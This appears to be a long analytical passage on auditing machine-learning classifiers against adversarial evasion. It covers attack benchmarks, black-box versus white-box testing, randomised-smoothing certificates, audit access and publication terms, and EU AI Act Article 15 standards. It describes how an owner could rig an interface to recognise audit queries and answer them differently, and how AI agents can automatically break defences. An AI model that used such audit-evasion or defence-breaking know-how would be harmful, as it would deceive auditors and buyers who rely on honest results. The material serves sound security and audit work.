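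The program that always gives the same answer would still be 54 per cent accurate under attack, because no alteration could change its answer. That beats all six detectors, including the BERT-based one that Orsini and colleagues identify as the most robust, which scored between 0.16 and 0.33. A ranking by accuracy under attack can therefore put a useless detector first, so an owner also needs to see each detector's ordinary accuracy.

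The false-positive rates on LIAR are even harder to compare. The same precision and recall figures imply that the positive class makes up about 46 per cent of the statements for the GloVe detectors and about 54 per cent for the BERT detectors, so the two groups probably treat opposite classes as positive. If so, one group's false-positive rate is the share of true statements labelled false, and the other's is the share of false statements labelled true.

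### What 157 articles can settle

The FakeNewsNet test has a different weakness, which is its size. If 55 per cent of 157 articles survive an attack, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 157) ≈ 0.08,

so the same attack on a much larger set of similar articles could leave an accuracy anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.63. This is precise enough to show that the BERT detectors did much worse than the word2vec ones. It isn't precise enough to rank the three searches on the best detector, where SGS and UCBS differ by about five articles. Even if SGS broke five articles that UCBS missed, and UCBS broke none that SGS missed, two equally good searches would produce a split that uneven one time in 16. With the larger budget of 45 per cent, the order reversed and UCBS left the lowest accuracy, by a point or two.

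Such an interval gives a likely upper limit on robust accuracy but not a lower one. For the BERT detector with the simple network, the figure of 0.13 has an interval of about 0.09 to 0.19. Robust accuracy on similar articles is unlikely to be above 0.19, but a better search might bring it to zero. More test articles would narrow the interval without improving the search.

The interval also does not account for variation from training the detector. With only 544 training articles, retraining the same network on a different selection could change the result, and nobody has measured by how much.

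### 576 attacks on seven datasets

Orsini and colleagues offer the same three searches for every application. These searches can run on any categorical data, but they may not find evasions equally well on all of it. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic evidence on whether an attack that works well in one domain also works well in another.

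They broke well-known gradient attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the measure of error to maximise, the method of taking steps and the rule for choosing which features to change. Combining the parts in every possible way produced 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these attacks on seven datasets: phishing websites, two collections of network intrusions, malware, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs.

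At each budget, the researchers recorded the lowest classifier accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produced. They then ranked the attacks by how closely they followed the curve formed by these minimums. No attack matched the curve at every budget.

The attack rankings depended heavily on the setting. When the budget limited how far any one feature could move, the attacks ranked almost identically on the two intrusion datasets. The rankings from the colour photographs didn't carry over to any other dataset. Changing how the classifier was trained could affect the rankings even more. On handwritten digits, with a budget on overall distance, the ten best attacks against an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445th against one trained to resist attacks.

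When the budget counted changed features, rankings carried over well between datasets, apart from the colour photographs. This is more encouraging for FEAT and AdvCat, which use that kind of budget. But the attacks were all white-box and treated the features as numbers, and the study left out domain rules, so it can't show whether FSGS or UCBS would keep its rank from one set of logs to another. FEAT's own experiments give reason for caution, because GradAttack matched FEAT's success rate on health records but trailed it by 33 percentage points on intrusion logs.

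An assessor can therefore use one general tool in many domains, but shouldn't choose a single attack for one domain because it worked best in another. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that a collection of attacks comes closest to an optimal attack.

### The same attack in different libraries

An assessor who has chosen an attack can still get a weak implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. It tested them on up to nine image classifiers and allowed at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each calculation of an output or a gradient as one query.

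An attack's optimality score is 100 per cent if it always finds a change as small as the smallest found by any tested attack. No attack reached 100 per cent. When the budget limited the number of changed features, the best attack scored 98.4 per cent on small photographs and the runner-up scored 85.3 per cent.

Differences between versions of the same attack were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. The APGD attack scored 90.9 per cent in its inventors' code but about 26 per cent in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox's version restarted from five random points instead of one, and therefore used up its queries before trying the smaller budgets. It might have done much better with more queries, so the low score partly reflects the toolbox's default settings.

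The code released by an attack's inventors isn't always the best version of it. On larger photographs, with a limit on overall distance, the inventors' version of APGD scored 36.2 per cent, while another library's scored 95.9 per cent. The two versions maximised different measures of error. The researchers also found programming mistakes that made some attacks crash.

These differences matter even to companies that never write their own attacks. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a testing framework from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. The framework's adversarial attack component relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and includes DeepFool. The toolbox's version of DeepFool scored 32.3 per cent in AttackBench. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises checking an implementation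 carefully before relying on it.

AttackBench covers neither categorical data nor gradient-free searches. An assessor who uses FSGS or UCBS could still check the code against known answers by training a small tree ensemble on the owner's coded data, finding the smallest evasion for each input with an exact solver, and counting how many of these the search misses. The miss rate against an LSTM may differ, but a search that does badly on the trees needs fixing before the audit starts.

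### Black-box attacks on defended models

AdvCat's assessor works without access to the model's internals. This makes surprisingly little difference on undefended image classifiers, but *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that it matters a great deal once the owner has trained the model to resist attacks.

They ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 photographs, against an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. LGV, an attack that works through a surrogate model, fooled the ordinary classifier on 90 per cent of the images and the defended one on about 3 per cent. Square, the best black-box attack on the defended classifier, fooled it on 16 per cent. AutoAttack, a standard collection of mostly white-box attacks, fooled it on 44 per cent.

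The results were similar for Swin-L, a large network that is one of the most robust models available. Square succeeded on 8.7 per cent of the images and AutoAttack on 26 per cent. On both models, the best black-box attack had about a third of AutoAttack's success rate. A black-box audit could therefore make a model whose owner has worked on robustness look much more robust than it is.

Part of the problem was a poor choice of surrogate. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with queries to the target, succeeded against the defended model Swin-L 1.3 per cent of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.6 per cent with robust ones. Against an undefended model, ordinary surrogates did better by an average of 35 percentage points. An assessor who doesn't know how the owner trained the model should try both kinds.

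These experiments used images with small changes to every pixel, so the gap may differ in size for logs. FEAT's gradient-free version also found fewer evasions than FEAT on the intrusion data, but that classifier had no defence. The closest test for a service like AdvCat would be to run FSGS and a white-box attack on the same adversarially trained log classifier, but Orsini and colleagues did not study robust training.

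### Accuracy at every budget

AdvCat's DeepLog tables use a single budget, which lets the attacker change up to five of the ten entries. An accuracy of 0.00 at that budget could mean that the detector fails after one change, which would be alarming, or only after five, when the attacker has rewritten half of its input.

Plotting accuracy against budget prevents misleading comparisons between attacks. In Sheatsley and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attacks DeepFool and FAB sharply reduced accuracy with very small changes but never got it below 1 per cent. Attacks are commonly compared by the budget they need to reach that level, and by that measure both failed completely.

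For categorical data, the curve can start with an exact value for robust accuracy at a budget of one change. Trying every one-entry change to a 20-entry log sequence takes 22,040 queries, which FSGS already uses in its first round. If none of these changes evades the classifier, the sequence is certainly safe at that budget, provided that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the exact value is also an upper bound at every larger budget.

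The results at the largest budget are a useful check on the search. With a budget of 20, the attacker can replace the whole sequence with one that the classifier puts in another class, so the attack should succeed on every input. Cinà and colleagues use the same check for images, and treat an attack as faulty or wrongly applied if it fails on any input with an unlimited budget. If a search fails on 10 per cent of log sequences at a budget of 20, its results at a budget of five probably overstate the classifier's robustness too.

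The assessor should fix the budgets before seeing any results. Confiance.ai's process begins with a written requirement for the largest drop in performance allowed at a given strength of perturbation. Without one, an owner can pick the budget at which the results look best.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

A defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness. The usual example is gradient masking, where a step in the model, such as an input filter, makes the gradients useless to the attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, masking and related effects are the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defence works to bypass it.

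FEAT would be vulnerable to masking because it ranks features by their gradients. AdvCat's searches don't use gradients, but an owner could accidentally distort their results in other ways. If the interface rounds confidence scores to one decimal place, for example, a swap that lowers the score for "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.76 appears to do nothing, so a greedy search has no basis for keeping it. An assessor who notices the rounding can switch to a label-only method. If the interface adds random noise instead, the assessor can repeat each query and average the answers.

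Black-box attackers can also adapt to defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences for image classifiers against adaptive black-box attacks on two datasets. On each dataset, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 per cent.

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert for each defence, which doesn't suit a cheap, automatic service, but this is changing. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of AI agents broke 37 per cent of the defences from real research code, compared with 13 per cent for the single agent mentioned earlier, and agents have kept improving since. An assessor could now reasonably ask an agent to read the description of the owner's defence and adapt the search to it, then confirm each resulting evasion with a query.

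### Certified lower bounds

Even the best attacks can only lower the upper bound. To show that an input is safe, the assessor needs a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration within the budget changes the classifier's answer. The exact solvers for tree ensembles provide one. For other models, Awadid and Robert note that formal proof may be impossible because the model is too complex, the data has too many dimensions or the available tools don't support that type of model.

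Randomised smoothing avoids most of these difficulties by changing the classifier. The smoothed version adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Two similar inputs produce overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small alteration can change only a limited share of the answers. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, this limit depends only on the share of copies that got the original answer and the size of the alteration, so it applies to any model architecture.

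Log entries can't take small amounts of numerical noise, but a program can delete them at random. *RS-Del* (2023) uses random deletion to certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, with malware detection as its main example. The reasoning is simple for substitutions. Suppose the smoothed detector deletes each entry with a probability of 0.9, and an intruder swaps five entries. The deletions remove all five swapped entries with a probability of

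0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and what remains is then exactly what would have remained without the swaps. The intruder can therefore change at most 41 per cent of the answers. If 95 per cent of the copies were "urgent" before, at least 54 per cent still are, and the detector's answer stays the same. With six swaps the guaranteed share falls to about 48 per cent, so the certificate stops at five.

An outside assessor could calculate this from labels alone, without seeing the model. A thousand copies give a reliable enough estimate of the 95 per cent, so one sequence takes about 1,000 queries, compared with 22,065 for UCBS. The certificate also needs no domain rules, because it covers every possible swap, realistic or not.

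Smoothing makes the detector less accurate. Deleting 90 per cent of a 20-entry sequence leaves two entries on average, and few detectors could recognise an intrusion from those. A program file is much longer, so plenty remains for a malware detector to use even after most of the file is deleted. The certificate doesn't apply to the original detector, so the owner also has to deploy the smoothed one, which requires many classifications per session.

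*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that when records mix categories and numbers, a classifier's owner can't certify the two parts separately and combine the results. For a card payment, one certificate might cover any single change of device type and another any change of up to $50 in the amount, but making both changes at once could still fool the classifier. The paper derives a joint certificate that covers both kinds of change.

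If the owner can use smoothing, the assessor should both certify and attack the smoothed detector. If the certificate covers 40 of 100 sequences at a budget of five, and the attacks break 45 others, robust accuracy on those 100 sequences is between 40 and 55 per cent. The assessor can then use the remaining queries on the 15 undecided sequences.

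## Who commissions the attack, and what auditors and regulators can require

An owner might have a classifier attacked to find out what to fix, to reassure a customer or insurer, or to satisfy a regulator. The search for evasions can be the same each time, but the owner's interests differ. An owner who wants to fix the classifier should ask for the strongest attack available, because any evasion it misses stays in the product. An owner who wants to sell the classifier gains from a weak attack, because the buyer sees only high accuracy under attack and can't tell from that whether the classifier is robust or the attack was weak. If a regulator sets a pass mark, the owner gains from reaching it as cheaply as possible and has little reason to look for further weaknesses.

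An insurer also needs to know how often attackers will try and what each success will cost. Accuracy under attack gives neither figure.

### Choosing a flattering test

In AdvCat, the owner supplies the test inputs, and Orsini and colleagues describe the perturbation budget as a tunable setting of the service. Someone also has to choose the search method and the time limit. An owner who controls all four can make a weak classifier look strong. DeepLog's owner, for example, could commission an audit that uses UCBS, which missed many of the evasions that FSGS found on the HDFS logs.

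The owner can influence the result even more by choosing the inputs. AdvCat's code is public, so the owner could attack 1,000 sequences in private. If the attack failed on 300, the owner could send 100 of those to the assessor, who would run the same search with the same limits and report that it failed on every sequence.

Even honest audits can mislead if the owner publishes only the best one. Suppose a fake-news detector's true accuracy under some attack is 0.55, and the owner commissions ten audits, each on a new random sample of 157 articles. Each result has a standard error of about 0.04. The best of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the owner could expect to publish an accuracy of about 0.61.

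A buyer can prevent much of this by setting the search, the budget and the query limit before the audit starts, and by asking the owner to disclose every earlier audit. The assessor should draw the test inputs at random from the owner's records. If the buyer has its own logs, the assessor can use those instead, so that the owner can't select the inputs.

### An interface that recognises the test

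The model's owner also controls the outputs the auditor sees. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know about a black-box test can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

AdvCat's workflow would make this easy, because the owner already has the test sequences and their correct classes. For each query, the interface could look for a test sequence that differs from it in five entries or fewer, and return that sequence's correct class with high confidence. The assessor would find no evasions at a budget of five, while the deployed detector stayed as weak as before. Comparing a query with 1,000 sequences of 20 entries takes well under a millisecond, so the assessor wouldn't notice the trick from the response time.

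Sequences supplied by the buyer would make this harder but still possible, because the monitors described earlier, which check for near-copies of recent queries, could detect a search in progress even if the sequence is new. Such a monitor is a legitimate defence if the owner runs it for every user, but if it runs only on the assessor's connection, the audit's results apply to a system that nobody else uses.

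The assessor can look for signs of this by raising the budget. A crude version of the trick starts giving real answers at the sixth change, so an implausible number of sequences would withstand five changes and fail at six. But an owner could hide the jump by varying the cut-off. A better check is to repeat some of the queries through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. The integer codes make this harder, because the deployed detector accepts only real events and the owner holds the key. A buyer with both an account and real logs could run the comparison without the owner's help.

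Casper and colleagues also note that a developer can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading explanations of harmful decisions. Many of these methods query the model with altered copies of an input, as attacks do, so an interface could detect their queries in a similar way.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An assessor with only query access has to guess which of a vast number of inputs to try. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, because they use queries to estimate a gradient that the owner could calculate directly, or attack a surrogate instead of the real model. The assessor also can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it stopped an attack. When an audit finds failures, the owner can do little with the results except retrain on those examples,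 which may not fix the cause.

The researchers recommend white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Someone assessing an intrusion detector would learn from the internal test results which weaknesses to try first. They might also learn that the owner had already attacked 1,000 sequences and picked out those that survived.

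Most of the paper's evidence comes from image and language models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text, because words are discrete, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. For categorical data, the value of gradients varies by dataset. Removing them hurt FEAT far more on the intrusion logs than on the malware reports. The case for full access is stronger with tree ensembles, because an assessor needs the complete model to run an exact search.

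Orsini and colleagues take the opposite position and require black-box access, to protect the owner's intellectual property. They also avoid surrogate models, which would take extra data and some knowledge of the target's architecture. Casper and colleagues report that Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

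Casper and colleagues reply that an owner can grant deeper access without releasing the model. Besides enclaves and other technical measures of the kind discussed earlier, they suggest three arrangements:

- The assessor develops the attack on a mock model with mock data, then submits the code for the owner to run on the real ones. FEAT would suit this arrangement, since the assessor could write and debug it on any LSTM with the same input format.
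- The assessor works at the owner's site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities.
- The assessor accepts legal duties like those of financial auditors, who sign confidentiality clauses and, in the United States, must by law avoid conflicts of interest.

They add that a company's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. But they concede that a flexible and secure interface for white-box tests remains an open problem, since an auditor could reconstruct the model's parameters from some internal quantities. An on-site audit would also be expensive for a small company with one fraud detector.

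*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit, the method works on any type of model, and queries are easy to repeat. It also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the queries reach the deployed system and the interface doesn't detect the audit and respond differently. White-box access has a similar weakness, because an owner could hand over a more robust model than the deployed one. A careful audit would therefore use white-box access where possible to find evasions, then confirm them on the deployed system.

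An owner testing its own classifier has no reason to limit the attack to queries, since its staff already have the model. An audit report for a buyer should at least state what access the assessor had, because Casper and colleagues consider that information necessary for interpreting any result.

### Who may publish the findings

Without a legal requirement, the owner and the assessor have to negotiate access and publication. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators of the most advanced AI models often get limited access, information and time. They also point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

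In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one arrangement for outside evaluation in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture remain off limits.

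Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's lowest tier covers narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need the company's approval to publish. The middle tier provides more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. According to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts also worried about the reviewers' independence, since the companies choose them.

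These terms concern language models, but the publication rule would suit a classifier audit too. An owner has good reason to withhold the exact swaps that hide an intrusion, since publishing them would help intruders, but no comparable reason to withhold the number of sequences that failed. A contract could let the owner redact only the swaps and let the assessor disclose the redaction.

### What Article 15 requires

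The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples.

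The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but specifies no attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they could read this as covering only accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a guide for future standards and measurement methods.

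A vague requirement can become a paperwork check. *Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes/no questions for showing compliance, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could produce such a report by running a weak attack on a handful of inputs. Tekeste and colleagues write in their survey that regulations and standards provide no direct technical assurance of robustness, though they can require organisations to validate it.

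No provider has to meet Article 15 yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
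| Products or their safety components (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Many of the classifiers that researchers attack would fall outside Article 15. The high-risk list doesn't include spam, malware or fake-news detection as such. A recital to the Act says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which would exclude an intrusion detector at a power company. The Act also exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. It could well cover a heart-failure predictor sold as a medical device. So the law would apply to some of the health and credit models in these experiments, but probably not to DeepLog.

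Even high-risk systems don't automatically face an outside attack, because the Act lets providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own conformity. National authorities can ask for documentation and data, but they can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have found other tests and checks insufficient. An authority may therefore begin with a report on an attack that the provider chose.

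### The European standard in preparation

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. That clause is about one page long and the clause on acceptance criteria is shorter still, which leaves little room for a catalogue of required attacks or separate pass marks for each type of classifier. The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't require providers to follow a test from any other standard.

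The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits images better than logs. It requires a perturbation that is small compared with a typical or expected input, and gives the example of artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system. A log sequence with five of its 20 entries replaced is not obviously a small perturbation. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A provider who tested only small changes could rely on the first definition to justify doing so.

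Providers can also depart from the draft's techniques if these are not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the alternative in their technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences vary so much between types of data, but someone still has to judge whether the justification is sound.

CEN-CENELEC sent the draft Article 15 standard out for comment in May 2026, with publication listed for 12 January 2027. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal lists that standard, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The first AI Act standard to reach that stage covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Providers will still have to comply if the Article 15 standard is late, because the new application dates are fixed.

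CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive round of comments, in which case the committee deals with the comments in the next version. An objection to the image-based definition could therefore come too late to change the first version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

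### Catalogues of attacks

Other official documents help an assessor plan a test but don't settle which results are good enough. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, for example, doesn't prescribe an attack or a pass mark.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) sets out a methodology for using formal methods, which makes it closer to the certificates discussed earlier than to a search like FSGS.

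*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a 2024 technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI, goes further and lists individual attacks. Its section on techniques that need no knowledge of the model has seven entries, including Boundary Attack and Square. Researchers developed these attacks mainly for images, and none is a general search over unordered categories. An assessor who chose attacks for a log classifier from this list would be following official guidance but might test very little.

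### What organisations and attackers do

Few studies examine what organisations do in practice. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and the interviews are old, so they can't show how many organisations test for evasion today.

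Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They compared the six most-studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI, and found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often give the attacker information that would rarely be available. By that standard, an audit that gives the attacker thousands of confidence scores is generous when the target is an intrusion detector whose answers go only to the security team.

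The phishing case that NIST describes, in which attackers cropped and blurred images, comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. The case suggests that an insurer trying to predict losses should ask for tests with simple alterations as well as an optimised search. A detector that fails after one obvious swap is a worse risk than one that fails only after 20,000 queries, even if both have a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of five. A regulator concerned with the worst case has more reason to require the optimised search.

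### Checking that the client owns the target

An attack service produces working evasions, so a criminal might try to hire it against someone else's classifier. A malware author could buy ordinary access to a commercial detector, pose as its owner and set up an interface that forwards the assessor's queries to it. AdvCat's integer codes would make this harder for the assessor to notice, because they hide what the classifier detects.

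The assessor can ask the client to prove that it controls the target. Website owners often do this by posting a code chosen by the verifier on their site. For a classifier, the assessor could pick a random input and ask the client to make the public product return an agreed, unusual answer to it for an hour. The assessor has to check the answer through an account it obtained independently, because an impostor could easily fake the answer on the interface set up for the audit.

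Many trust-critical classifiers have no public interface, so the assessor has to rely on documents and direct contact. A contract signed by an authorised officer is a start, but the assessor should confirm it using contact details found independently of the client. If another company hosts or supplies the model, the assessor may need its agreement too.

Many computer-crime laws, including the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend on whether access is authorised. Written permission from someone entitled to give it is therefore an assessor's main protection, but it doesn't cover everything. For example, a hospital can permit tests on its own computers, but its licence for a diagnostic classifier may forbid attacks on the vendor's servers. Even with permission to attack the classifier, the hospital must still comply with data protection law when it shares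 patient records for the test.

The contract should state which systems the assessor may query, which methods the assessor may use and when the test must stop. It should also state who keeps the successful alterations and for how long, because they will keep working until the owner fixes the classifier.
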